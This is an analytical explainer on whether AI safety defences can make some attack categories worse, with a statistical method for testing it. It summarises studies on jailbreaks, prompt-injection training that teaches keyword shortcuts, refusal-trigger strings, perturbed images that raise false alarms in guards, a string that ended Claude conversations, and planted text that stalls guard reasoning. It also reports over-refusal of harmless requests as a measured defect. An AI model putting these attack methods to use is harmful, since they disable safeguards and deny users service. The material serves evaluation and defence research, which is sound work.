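Only one result in the table is higher than with no guidance. Steering away from hate raised the harmful rate on sexual prompts from 67.2% to 72.4%. A simple comparison of these two proportions gives p ≈ 0.07, and the paper doesn't report how many outcomes changed in each direction, which a matched test would need. The paper's text also describes the 64.6% for illegal activity as an increase, although it is below the baseline.

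The rate also rose by 5.4 points with SAFREE, a method that removes harmful meaning from the encoded prompt, and by 5.5 points when SLD used a shorter keyword list. These repeats are not independent, because they use the same prompts and baseline run. With a longer keyword list the rise shrank to 0.2 points, and on the newer Stable Diffusion 3 the rate fell slightly, from 51.0% to 50.2%. Steering away from the wrong harm may amplify another, but so far the effect is small and depends on the model and keywords.

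The evidence that combining categories weakens the guidance is stronger. The effect also appeared on Stable Diffusion 3, where the harmful rate on sexual prompts was 7.8% with the matching direction and 18.2% with all seven categories. To avoid it, Xiang and colleagues built Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), which compares each category's direction with the prompt's direction at every step and steers away only from the closest match. On a broader set of prompts from T2VSafetyBench, which also supplied the prompts above, the harmful rate was 58.3% with no guidance, 25.2% with ordinary SLD and 9.8% with CASG.

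Picking one category in advance worked less reliably. When GPT-4o classified each prompt and SLD used only that category's keywords, the harmful rate on T2VSafetyBench fell to 12.3%. On Unsafe Diffusion, another test set, the rate was 20.1%, which was worse than ordinary SLD (15.7%) but better than no guidance (52.3%). Xiang and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to misclassified prompts, which would make SLD steer away from the wrong harm.

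### Training a model to refuse

Training changes the target model itself, so it can affect how the model responds to requests that look nothing like the training examples. Yeo and colleagues tested ordinary safety fine-tuning, which trains a model on plain harmful requests paired with safe answers. It cut DeepInception's success rate on Qwen from 63% to 5%, but PAIR's success rate on Llama rose from 88% to 98%.

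That ten-point rise has p ≈ 0.01 in Fisher's exact test, which is not significant after correcting for the thirteen comparisons between this defence and the baseline. A request also counted as broken under PAIR if any of up to 45 tries succeeded, so small differences in luck or in the search could account for part of the rise.

BackdoorAlign, a defence for models that customers fine-tune on their own data, raised attack success much more. It adds refusals to the training data along with a secret string, which the operator later places in the system prompt to trigger safe behaviour. With the defence, the success rate of prefilling attacks rose from 41% to 75% on Llama and from 56% to 86% on Qwen.

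Those increases are too large to be due to chance, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the defence. To test BackdoorAlign as intended, Yeo and colleagues trained the defended models on harmful answers as well as on the protective examples. The prefilling test compared them with undefended models that had no harmful training. A fair baseline would be a model with the same harmful training but no BackdoorAlign, and the prefilling results don't include one. In the results that do include this baseline, BackdoorAlign cut attack success from 71% to 1% on Llama and from 70% to 11% on Qwen.

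Defensive training doesn't have to backfire. Yeo and colleagues' own method trains a model to begin every answer by stating the intention behind the request. It lowered all thirteen attack success rates, including PAIR's on Llama, which fell from 88% to 19%. It also reduced refusals of harmless requests on two of the three models. These results are compatible with the finding by Ri and colleagues that the start of a model's reasoning largely determines the outcome, since the method controls what the model writes first.

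### The Autonomy Tax

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, report that training against prompt injection made models much worse at refusing attacks. They tested StruQ, which trains a model to use special markers to separate instructions from other text, and SecAlign, which trains it to prefer safe answers over answers that obey a planted instruction. Meta SecAlign is Meta's version of SecAlign. No separate guard checks for attacks, so an attack counts as detected when the target model refuses it.

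| Model | Attacks refused | Harmless items refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no defensive training | 82.7% | 0.0% |
| with StruQ | 37.4% | 70.5% |
| with SecAlign | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Mistral-7B, no defensive training | 12.8% | 0.0% |
| with StruQ | 18.0% | 54.5% |
| with SecAlign | 6.6% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defensive training | 79.6% | 0.6% |
| with Meta SecAlign | 68.0% | 0.2% |

Li and Zhao attribute these results to shortcut learning. In the training data, attacks often contain words such as "ignore" or "override", and harmless text rarely does. A model can then do well in training by reacting to these words without learning to recognise a threat. Such a model would miss attacks that avoid the words, for example by encoding them, and refuse harmless text that contains them.

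The refusals of harmless text fit this account. StruQ on Llama refused 43 of 61 technical documents that contained such words in a harmless context. SecAlign refused 14 of the 31 that also discussed security but only 1 of the other 30, which suggests that it had learned to respond to a combination of words and topic.

The fall in attack detection on Llama-3-8B is much harder to interpret because of how Li and Zhao chose the test items. They ran six models on 1,000 prompts and selected 289 attacks from the results. They picked 160 because an untrained model had refused them and a defended model had complied, and the other 129 because they had succeeded against several defended models.

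This selection would make defensive training look harmful even if it had no effect on average. Suppose two models each refuse 80% of 500 attacks, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, each will refuse 80 attacks that the other misses. If a test included only the attacks that the first model refuses and the second misses, detection would appear to fall from 100% to 0%, although the models are equally good.

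Li and Zhao acknowledge that they designed the set to show what kinds of failure occur, not to estimate how well a defence performs overall. The fall from 82.7% to between 26.7% and 37.4% therefore can't show that either method raised attack success. The scoring also counts only refusals, so a model that ignored a planted instruction and carried on with the user's task would count as a miss, even though that behaviour is safe.

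### Results on attacks chosen without regard to failures

The two Llama-3.1 rows seem to come from a fairer test. One refusal among 61 harmless items would be 1.6%, so a refusal rate of 0.2% is impossible with that set. The Meta SecAlign figures match a separate run that Li and Zhao describe, which used all 1,000 prompts, half of them attacks. In that run, the trained model refused 68.0% of attacks, versus 79.6% for the model without defensive training. That is 58 more successful attacks out of 500, far more than chance would produce.

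This is the best evidence in the study that defensive training raised attack success, but it comes from a run in which the attacks arrived as ordinary user messages. Meta SecAlign relies on the application to label outside material, such as web pages and tool results, with a special "input" role. When Li and Zhao gave the attacks that role, the trained model refused 79.6% of them, the same share as the untrained model.

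They object that an application can't apply the label correctly without already knowing which text is malicious. This is true when users paste an attack into their own message, but less convincing for retrieved documents and tool results, because the application knows where they came from and can label them all as untrusted.

In the run with the input role, Meta SecAlign refused 97.2% of attacks that tried to remove the model's restrictions, but direct harmful requests succeeded 53.4% of the time. Li and Zhao see this as further evidence that the model learned to recognise keywords, since direct requests lack the usual jailbreak phrases.

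But they give no undefended rate for either category, so the 53.4% could be a rise, a fall or no change. If the test contained only these two categories, the overall figures imply that about 174 of the 500 attacks were direct requests, of which 93 succeeded. The untrained model let through 102 attacks in total, and anywhere from none to all of those could have been direct requests. Training could therefore have raised the success rate of direct requests by up to about 53 percentage points or lowered it by up to about 5.

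### Keyword learning or lost refusals

Keyword learning explains why a trained model would miss an encoded attack, but it does not by itself explain why the model would do worse than it did before training. The original model had no such shortcut and still refused many of these attacks, so the training must also have weakened the model's existing refusals.

Further training can weaken refusals even when it isn't meant as a defence against prompt injection. In the small-model study by Wang and colleagues, MiniCPM-2B gave harmful answers to 19% of plain harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, and to 46% after an added stage of direct preference optimisation, the training method that SecAlign also uses. Lost refusals would fit the Mistral results too. The untrained Mistral model refused few of the selected attacks, so it had few refusals to lose, and neither defence changed its rate by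 more than about six points.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If keywords are the problem, the developer needs to add more varied attacks to the training data, and more harmless text that contains the same words. If the model has lost its earlier refusals, the developer needs to mix ordinary safety examples into the training. A control model with the same amount of fine-tuning but no attack examples would help to tell the two explanations apart, provided it was tested on all 1,000 prompts and not only those the defended models had failed.

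## Attacks that exist only because there is a guard

A guard is also a new component to attack. An attacker may try to make it block harmless requests, stall it, or get it to write harmful text of its own. These attacks are impossible without a guard, so the success rate in these categories is usually zero or close to it on the undefended system. Almost any success against the guarded system is therefore an increase that the guard caused.

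### When being blocked is the goal

The proof that a blocking-only guard cannot raise attack success assumes that a blocked request is a failed attack. For an attacker who wants other people's requests refused, a block is a success, and the result reverses. Let u be the probability that the target model refuses a harmless request by itself, and b the probability that the guard blocks it. With the guard in place,

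probability of refusal = b + (1 − b) × u.

This is never smaller than u, so a blocking-only guard can't reduce forced refusals.

The undefended rate u may be well above zero, because models with safety training also refuse requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, searched for short strings that trigger a refusal when added to a harmless request. Strings optimised against Llama Guard 3 made it flag 98.8% of harmless test requests. The same method made Vicuna-1.5-7B, a chat model with no separate guard, refuse 99.9%.

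GPT-4o refused only 0.7% of requests that carried the strings built for Llama Guard 3. By the formula, placing Llama Guard 3 in front of GPT-4o would raise the refusal rate under this attack from 0.7% to about 99%. Zhang and colleagues did not test that combination, but they measured both of the rates used in the calculation. When they searched for strings that would make GPT-4o itself refuse, the highest refusal rate they reached was 15.5%.

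The attacker has to get the string into someone else's requests, for example by tampering with the prompt template in a user's software or by publishing a template that people adopt. Newer guards were no safer, with success averaging 76% on the first Llama Guard and 93% on Llama Guard 3 across seven versions of the attack. Two existing defences, including one that randomly alters the input as SmoothLLM does, lowered these rates, but the guards then detected fewer than 30% of genuinely unsafe prompts.

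### False alarms from altered images

An image can spread more easily than a tampered template, because people download pictures and use them in their own requests. Shi, Yin and colleagues tested this attack in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (August 2026) on four guards that read an image and its accompanying text together. They made small changes to harmless photographs so that a guard's internal representation of each one resembled that of unsafe images. The attacker doesn't know what a user will ask about the picture, so the changes have to work with many different requests.

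A perturbation budget limits how far the attacker can change each colour value of each pixel. The study used budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, which allow changes of up to 8 and 16 steps on the 0 to 255 colour scale. It measured success with three sets of prompts: the "shadow" prompts used to build the attack, ten generic questions that could be asked about any picture, and ten realistic requests written for each image, such as removing the background. The table gives the share of harmless inputs flagged as unsafe for photographs from TextVQA, a collection of images with questions. Each cell shows the result for the smaller budget first.

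| Guard | Shadow prompts | Generic questions | Realistic requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 98.4% → 98.9% | 76.8% → 77.6% | 78.4% → 82.8% |
| LLaVA-Guard v1.2 | 96.7% → 98.2% | 75.4% → 73.2% | 77.5% → 79.2% |
| Qwen-Guard v1.2 | 94.8% → 97.1% | 77.5% → 82.3% | 80.6% → 85.9% |
| ShieldVLM | 92.5% → 95.3% | 66.8% → 71.2% | 70.4% → 75.6% |

On a second image collection, VQAv2, the attack success rate with realistic requests ranged from 72.8% to 84.3%. These requests are the fairest test because a real attacker could not choose the user's wording.

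The unperturbed control images triggered false alarms in 0% to 0.4% of cases. This rate is near zero partly because Shi and colleagues kept only photographs that Llama Guard 3 Vision classified as safe, and replaced any prompt that triggered a false alarm when paired with a clean image. The control therefore shows that the perturbation caused the alarms, but it doesn't measure how often these guards flag ordinary requests.

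In another test, images built to fool one guard triggered false alarms in the other three only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time, which rules out the possibility that the altered images simply looked unsafe. The attack exploits how a particular guard represents images, so the attacker needs that guard's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open guard, but an operator whose guard is private would be much safer from this version of the attack.

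Ordinary image processing helped only a little. With the smaller budget, JPEG compression cut the attack's success against Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing cut it to 61.4%. Shi and colleagues could also choose which false label the guard gave, and made it label harmless pictures as violent crime about 81% of the time. This could be worse for a user than a refusal if the service suspends accounts over such labels.

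### Stopping or stalling a check

One trigger for false refusals was a test string in Anthropic's documentation. It made Claude models stop with a refusal so that developers could check how their software handled one. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains how the string could be used for denial of service, and notes that Anthropic had patched the behaviour as of May 2026. Before the patch, the blogger aphyr reported in *Blocking Claude* that putting the string in a web page could end a conversation when Claude read the page.

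A forced refusal can also help an attacker avoid scrutiny. Olejnik describes an automated review that passes a document or source code to a model. If the submission contains a reserved string, the model call may end before the review runs its checks. The attacker then avoids those checks if the surrounding software accepts submissions with unfinished reviews; otherwise, the attacker has only caused a nuisance.

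Guards that write out their reasoning before a verdict have a similar weakness. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text resembling a safety analysis in material an agent would read. The guard treated the text as part of its own task, and its reasoning grew to between 13 and 63 times its normal length across eight guard models, including the one used to develop the attack. In tests with complete agent systems, the delay grew by up to 148 times. For a coding agent that read a poisoned project file, the researchers estimate that safety checks for a single task would take 59 minutes instead of about 2.

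A guard that returns only a score has no written reasoning to prolong. For other guards, an operator can set a time limit, but must decide what happens when the guard exceeds it. If the system blocks the action, the attacker has denied service to the user. If the system allows the action, the guard won't stop a harmful instruction planted beside the stalling text. The success rate of such instructions could then return to the undefended level, but would not rise above it.

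Zhou and colleagues compared poisoned inputs with harmless ones, with a guard present in both cases. They therefore measured how much an attacker can slow down a guard, but did not compare attacks on systems with and without one. Attackers can also stall ordinary language models, so the undefended rate for this category may not be exactly zero.

### Guards that answer the prompt

Many guard models started as chat models that developers then trained to output a verdict, but this training sometimes fails. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten public guards on 1,445 prompts (935 harmful, 510 harmless) in 21 categories. Two guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%.

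These percentages count all long, conversational replies, whether or not they were harmful. Software picked out the replies, and Young checked only a sample by hand. Some of the published examples are harmful in principle, such as a reply in which Nemotron adopts the persona of an unrestricted model. Others are harmless, including a customer-service conversation about a return and a general description of how a bank verifies payments. Young describes complete disinformation articles and step-by-step instructions, but the test limited each response to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. So the two guards produced some harmful text, but the study doesn't establish how often.

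The wording of the test may have contributed. Guards can be sensitive to the template that surrounds the prompt, and Young tried seven templates on five of the guards. Between 13% and 21% of Nemotron's outputs contained no verdict that his software could read. An operator who used a guard as its developer intended might see fewer such failures.

A guard's reply can harm someone only if it reaches a user or another component that acts on it, for example if the system shows it to the user as an explanation or passes it to an agent as trusted input. In a typical system, software reads the guard's verdict and discards the rest of the reply. If the reply contains no verdict, the software must still treat the prompt as either safe or unsafe. If it assumes "safe", the prompt goes to the target model as if there were no guard, and if it assumes "unsafe", the system may refuse a harmless request.

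### A fall in detection on new prompts

Young's study is better known for finding that Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard overall, classified 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 prompts Young wrote for the study. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as research or corporate security work.

The small number of harmless prompts in the new set doesn't explain the fall. Young's overall figures imply that the guard flagged about 90% of the harmful public prompts and 29% to 36% of the harmful new ones. He suggests the guard may have seen the public prompts in training, though he notes that his data can't prove this. He also wrote the new prompts in styles he expected to work.

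Some of the labels are also debatable. Young's examples of borderline prompts include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and many people would consider the answer useful safety information. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper about a different guard, found that questionable labels accounted for a substantial share of that guard's apparent misses. With only 145 prompts, Young gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The fall is far larger than this margin, but its exact size depends on how one labels the borderline prompts.

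Qwen3Guard does not amplify attacks by missing prompts, however many it misses, because a missed prompt reaches the target model unchanged. Young tested the guards alone, so the study contains no attack success rates for a target model.

### Which attacker goals to count

Whether attacks on the guard count as amplification depends on which outcomes count as success.

| Outcome | Only harmful answers from the target model count | Anything the attacker wants counts |
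|---|---|---|
| The guard blocks harmless requests | Not amplification | Amplification |
| The guard stalls and holds up the system | Not amplification | Amplification, if the delay exceeds what the attacker could cause without a guard |
| The guard writes harmful text that reaches a user | Not amplification | Amplification, if users receive more harmful text than without the guard |
| The guard misses a harmful prompt | Not amplification | Not amplification |

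There is a good argument for the broader definition. A competitor who wants to disrupt a service benefits from false alarms, but an evaluator who counts only harmful answers will record each one as harmless or even as a successful block. The definition of attack success rate also covers any outcome the attacker wants.

But the broader definition makes amplification almost unavoidable. Nearly every guard has some false positives, and an attacker who can trigger them will succeed more often than with no guard. Saying that a guard amplifies forced refusals is therefore not very informative without also stating the size of the effect and the access the attacker needs.

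Combining attacks with different goals in one average is also misleading. Suppose a guard cuts jailbreak success from 30% to 10% but raises the success of forced-refusal attacks from 0% to 80%. In a test with 900 jailbreaks and 100 forced-refusal attempts, overall attack success falls from 27% to 17%. With 500 of each, it rises from 15% to 45%. Neither average is much use to an operator, because refusing a holiday photo and providing weapon instructions are not equally bad. Reporting the two rates separately, with the attacker's goal stated for each, is more informative.

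An attack that gets the guard itself to write harmful text, however, may have the same goal as an ordinary jailbreak. A user who receives harmful instructions is unlikely to care which model wrote them. A judge that scores only the target model's answers will miss this harm, so it makes more sense to score whatever text the system delivers. The undefended rate is then no longer zero, since the target model might have answered the same prompt without the guard.

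The NeMo check refused nearly every clean query on Llama-4. Over-blocking like this, with no attacker involved, counts toward the false positive rate and is not amplification under either definition, though it can make a service just as unusable.

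## How to test whether a defence made a category worse

If attacks in one category succeed more often with a defence than without it, an evaluator still has to show that the defence was the cause. Chance, a different set of attacks or an inconsistent judge could produce the same rise. The following procedure helps to tell these causes apart:

1. Before any run, assign every attack to a category and fix the judge, the threshold for success and the smallest rise that would matter.
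2. Run the same stored attacks with and without the defence.
3. Run the undefended system on those attacks a second time.
4. Include harmless items in every run.
5. Log what the defence did to each item.
6. Count changed outcomes separately for the items that the defence touched and those it left alone.
7. Test the change in each category, with a correction for the number of categories.

### Decisions before the first run

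An evaluator who chooses the categories after seeing the results can nearly always find one that got worse. The analysis is simpler if each attack belongs to only one category. If attacks combine several techniques, the categories share items, and the evaluator has to account for this overlap in the statistics.

The threshold for success needs to be fixed for the same reason. In Counter-GEO-Bench, for example, Granite Guardian seemed to help or hurt depending on the threshold.

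The evaluator should also decide how large a rise would matter, say 3 percentage points. Without such a tolerance, a test that finds no significant rise can look reassuring when it was too small to detect one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on a method that fixes such bounds in advance. An evaluator can conclude that a safety filter did not make a category meaningfully worse only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies below the tolerance.

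### The same attacks in every run

Using stored attacks is easy when the attacks are fixed prompts, but attacks that search for a prompt find different ones in each run.

Alotaibi and Ahmed show how misleading separate searches can be. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the attack succeeded 15% of the time with no defence and 50% against the defence that votes over character-scrambled copies, which looks like severe amplification. They then took the final prompts from one run of each search and tried both sets on both systems.

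| Source of the prompts | Success with no defence | Success with voting defence |
|---|---|---|
| Search against the undefended model | 15% | 17% |
| Search against the voting defence | 42% | 53% |

Most of the apparent rise in attack success came from the prompts. The search against the defence ran for longer and found prompts that also worked much better on the undefended model. On identical prompts, attack success with and without the defence differed by 2 points for one set and 11 points for the other, and neither difference is statistically significant.

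The 11-point difference may still be partly real if scrambling a prompt makes Llama-2 less likely to refuse. In the separate searches, Llama-2 refused 70 of 100 prompts without the defence and only 4 with it. Those counts also come from different prompts, so they don't show whether scrambling caused the drop.

On Vicuna-7B, separate searches had the opposite bias. The voting defence appeared to lower attack success by 9 points in those searches, but it lowered success by 22 points, from 76% to 54%, on the prompts found by searching against the undefended model.

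Stored attacks can't measure how well an attacker who adapts to the defence would do, so an evaluator may also want to search for new attacks on both the defended and undefended systems. Both searches should get the same number of tries, and the evaluator should also score the prompts found on the defended system against the undefended one.

### A repeat baseline run

Two runs of the same undefended system rarely give identical results. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured several sources of this variation:

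- **The target model.** When they reran 700 stored prompts, 6.3% of the answers differed, although the model always chose its most likely next word. When two words were almost equally likely, the choice depended on how the software had grouped the prompts for processing.
- **The judge.** It gave a different verdict on success in 4.7% of 6,474 pairs of identical calls.
- **The attack.** When they repeated the whole search against the undefended model, the correlation between the two sets of outcomes was only 0.62. At a success rate of 74%, this means that about 15% of outcomes changed with no defence present.

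Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero makes it always pick the most likely word. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against using this setting to remove this noise, because it changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSafetyBench*, show how much category results can vary between identical runs. Their benchmark tests agents that use skills by hiding attacks in skill files and the material around them, while the user's request stays harmless. They ran the same 60 attacks three times on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, with no defence, and the attacks succeeded 25, 25 and 29 times.

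The totals were fairly stable, but each of the six risk domains contained only 10 attacks. In the domain that covers leaked data and corrupted outputs, successes rose from 2 in the first run to 6 in the second. An evaluator who had installed a filter between those two runs might have reported that the filter tripled attack success in that domain.

In a repeat baseline run, about as many attacks should change from failure to success as from success to failure. If the changes are lopsided, something else probably differed between the runs. For example, the provider may have updated the model. Running all the conditions at the same time, in mixed order, makes such differences less likely.

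### Errors by the judge

A judge can distort a comparison even if it scores every answer. Suppose it recognises a share s of the real successes and wrongly counts a share e of the failures as successes. Then

measured success rate = s × true rate + e × (1 − true rate).

Let s be the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and e the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If s and e are the same in both runs, the measured change equals the true change multiplied by (s − e). An imperfect judge that does better than guessing will therefore understate the change but get its sign right. If the judge's errors differ between the runs, the measured rate can rise even when the true rate hasn't changed. For example, suppose the true rate is 40% in both runs and the judge never counts a failure as a success. If it recognises 80% of successes in the undefended run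 and 90% in the defended run, it will report rates of 32% and 36%. Chouldechova and colleagues note that confidence intervals account for sampling variation but not for systematic errors like this.

Such errors can occur when a judge refuses to grade an answer. In the study by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the judge returned a refusal instead of a score for 240 of 8,003 answers. A second judge, from a different developer, graded all 240 and counted 167 as successful attacks. Treating the first judge's refusals as failed attacks would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 points per defence.

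The guard model was an exception because it blocked nearly every prompt from the main attack, so the judge had almost no harmful answers to read and never declined to grade one. The error would therefore have lowered the undefended rate from 74% to 66% but left the guard's rate at 3%, understating how much the guard helped. If a defence made harmful answers sound milder, the judge might grade answers that it would otherwise have declined, and attack success would seem to rise by several points.

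An evaluator should count the answers that the judge refuses to grade as a separate group, send them to another judge or a person, and report the range of possible results. For the undefended system in this study, the range was 66% to 75%. A person who checked 197 of the answers agreed with the second judge on 77% of them, so a second judge doesn't remove all the uncertainty.

The study also reduced noise in two other ways. The judge scored each distinct answer five times, and the majority verdict was used. Identical answers always received the same verdict, so a defence that left an answer unchanged could not appear to change the outcome.

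Some tests can use a script instead of a language-model judge. For each attack, Jin and colleagues use a script that checks the files and records the agent leaves behind for evidence that the attack succeeded, such as a leaked password. On three agents, the scripts gave the same result as a separate language-model judge in about 93% to 94% of cases.

Testing the defence on harmless items also reveals broken implementations, such as the NeMo check on Llama-4, and shows how often the judge records a success when there was no attack. If the filter deletes passages, these items provide the false positive rate used in the odds rule.

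### What the defence did to each item

For each item, the log should record whether the defence blocked it, deleted or rewrote something, added text, or did nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 stored attack prompts through each of seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B and counted how often the target model's own answer came back unchanged. The table puts these counts beside the success rates from the separate searches. The two probes are small classifiers that take the target model's internal state as input.

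| Safeguard | Attack success | Answers unchanged, of 800 | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 800 | 8% |
| Prompt that primes refusal | 75% | 3 | 39% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 800 | 15% |
| Unusual-text detector | 74% | 793 | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 770 | 26% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 800 | 8% |
| Vote over scrambled copies | 65% | 0 | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 14 | 26% |

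Five of the six safeguards other than the guard model have attack success rates within the 95% interval for the undefended rate (69% to 79%), and two of those five are slightly above the undefended rate of 74%. The early-layer probe changed none of the 800 answers, so its one-point increase is almost certainly noise. The likelihood filter also changed none, so its two-point improvement is no more convincing.

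The log isn't enough to test the prompt that primes refusal, because that prompt altered almost every answer and left almost no unaltered ones to compare. For a defence like this, the evaluator has to rely on the repeat baseline run.

Some defences act on only some items. If attack success rose only on items that such a defence left alone, the defence did not cause the rise. The cause must be chance or some other difference between the runs, such as a changed prompt template. This assumes that the log records every item the defence acted on and that the defence handles each item separately.

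Whether an output filter acts depends on the model's answer, so the items it leaves untouched will be mostly those where the model happened to give a harmless answer in the defended run. This makes attack success on those items look artificially low. An evaluator can avoid this by storing the answers and applying the filter to them afterwards.

Counting blocked prompts can overstate how much a defence protects a model. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 stored prompts, but most of those attacks would have failed anyway, so outcomes with and without the probe were almost identical (a correlation of 0.965).

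Jin and colleagues found something similar when they tested a set of guardrails for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the model GLM-5.1. The guardrails check each action before the agent takes it, and they blocked eight actions across six of the 60 test cases. Attacks still succeeded in four of those six cases, and in 20 cases overall, compared with 19 without the guardrails. The guardrails mostly blocked openly destructive commands, and the agent could then do the unsafe thing another way.

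One extra success is not evidence of amplification, because it is well within the variation among the undefended Codex runs and the traces record no blocks in the other 54 cases. But the guardrails did not visibly help, and the number of tasks the agent fully completed fell from 20 to 17.

Written safety guidance did better on Codex with GPT-5.4. Successful attacks fell from 25 to 18, fewer than in any of the three undefended runs, but completed tasks also fell, from 20 to 15.

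### Testing one category

Because both runs use the same items, the evaluator can compare them item by item. Let n be the number of items in a category. Let G be the number of items on which the attack succeeds only with the defence, and L the number on which it succeeds only without it. The change in the success rate is

Δ = (G − L) / n.

Items with the same outcome in both runs cancel out. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in Δ, is

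SE = √(G + L − (G − L)²/n) / n,

and the 95% confidence interval is roughly Δ ± 1.96 × SE. This is the formula that Miller gives for paired differences, applied to yes/no outcomes.

Pairing usually makes the estimate more precise, since some requests are easier for an attacker in both runs. For the voting defence on Vicuna, Alotaibi and Ahmed report G = 15 and L = 43 over 300 attempts. The change is −9.3 points, with a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 3.7 if the two runs were treated as unrelated.

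McNemar's test gives a p-value for yes/no outcomes. If the defence has no effect, each changed outcome is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that G + L fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as G and L did. For large counts, a good approximation is to compare

(G − L)² / (G + L)

with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The test gives p = 0.0003 for the split of 15 and 43.

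An evaluator can't tell from two attack success rates alone whether a defence made a category worse, so the rise on Phi-4 in the audit by Pratap and colleagues remains inconclusive.

For graded outcomes, such as scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, an evaluator can use a paired bootstrap:

1. Subtract each item's undefended score from its defended score.
2. Draw n of these differences at random, with replacement, and take their average.
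3. Repeat this about 10,000 times.
4. Use the middle 95% of the averages as the confidence interval.

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for large tests with simple averages, where the standard error of the differences gives nearly the same interval.

Both methods assume that the items are independent. They are not if one query appears with several target models or in several categories, because a query that is easy to attack on one model is often easy on the others. The evaluator should then draw whole queries in the bootstrap and keep all of each query's items together. The matching standard error first adds up the deviations within each query:

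SE = √(sum over queries of (sum over that query's items of (difference − Δ))²) / n.

When Miller made this correction on a test that asks each of 250 maths questions in ten languages, the standard error of a model's score rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions, and cites another 2026 study as finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

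The 300 attempts in the Vicuna example cover only 100 different requests. McNemar's test can show that the voting defence had some effect on those requests, but an estimate of its effect on new requests should be based on resampling whole requests rather than individual attempts.

### Testing many categories

Suppose a defence is useless and each category is equally likely to rise or fall by chance. With eight independent categories, the probability that at least one appears to rise is

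1 − (1/2)^8 = 99.6%.

A rise in one of eight categories is not enough by itself to show that the defence made that category worse. Requiring p < 0.05 in each category helps, but the probability of at least one false alarm, in either direction, is still 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%.

Holm's correction keeps the probability of at least one false positive at or below 5%, even if the categories overlap. The evaluator sorts the p-values of the m categories from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. Once a p-value exceeds its threshold, the evaluator treats that category and all the remaining ones as not significant. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, applies the correction to every comparison, so a user can't test many and correct only for the few they report.

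Partial pooling addresses a different problem, which is that the most extreme category result usually overstates the true effect. It moves each category's estimate towards the average change:

pooled estimate = average + τ² / (τ² + SE²) × (Δ − average).

Here τ² is the variance of the true effects between categories. A simple estimate is the variance of the observed changes minus the average SE², or zero if that is negative. A category with few items has a large standard error, so pooling moves its estimate further. This can hide a real rise in a small category, so an evaluator should report both the pooled and unpooled estimates.

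Clinical researchers have long dealt with similar questions about subgroups of patients. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* distinguishes two patterns. In a quantitative interaction, a treatment helps every subgroup but by different amounts, as tamoxifen does for two types of breast cancer. In a qualitative interaction, it helps one subgroup and is useless or harmful in another. A defence that raises attack success in one category and lowers it in others shows a qualitative interaction.

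A significant fall in attack success in one category and no significant change in another does not show that the defence works differently in the two. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* makes this point about patients and recommends testing the difference between subgroups directly.

The Gail-Simon test checks whether effects really go in opposite directions. For each category, divide Δ by its standard error and square the result. Add up these squares for the categories that rose to get Q(rise), and for those that fell to get Q(fall). The test statistic Q is the smaller of the two. If the true effects all have the same sign, or are zero, Q should be small. With q independent categories, the p-value given in SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* is

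p = sum over h from 1 to q − 1 of C(q − 1, h) × (1/2)^(q − 1) × P(χ²(h) > Q),

where χ²(h) is a chi-square variable with h degrees of freedom.

SAS's version of the Gail-Simon test starts from tables of separate treatment groups, so its standard errors would ignore the pairing. The function Held describes in *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon* takes each subgroup's effect and standard error directly, which suits paired results. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes the usual tests of this kind as biased and not very powerful. The test often misses real reversals, so a non-significant result doesn't show that the defence is safe in every category.

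### How many items a test needs

The number of pairs a category needs depends on the size of the rise and on how many outcomes change in either direction. Let c be the share of outcomes that change and δ the rise to detect. For yes/no outcomes and one try per item, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (c − δ²) / δ².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real.

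| Share of outcomes that change | Pairs to detect a 5-point rise | Pairs to detect a 10-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | about 460 | about 110 |
| 20% | about 620 | about 150 |
| 50% | about 1,560 | about 380 |

These numbers are per category and do not include the correction for multiple comparisons. With eight categories, the strictest Holm threshold raises the number of pairs needed from 620 to about 1,010. Before running the full test, the evaluator can get a rough minimum for c by repeating the baseline run.

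Many published tests use 50 or 100 requests per attack. If 20% of outcomes change, 100 pairs can detect a rise of about 12 percentage points, so these tests will usually miss smaller rises.

Trying each request more than once can help when answers vary a lot between tries. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. More tries don't replace more requests, though, because they can't reduce the variation between requests.

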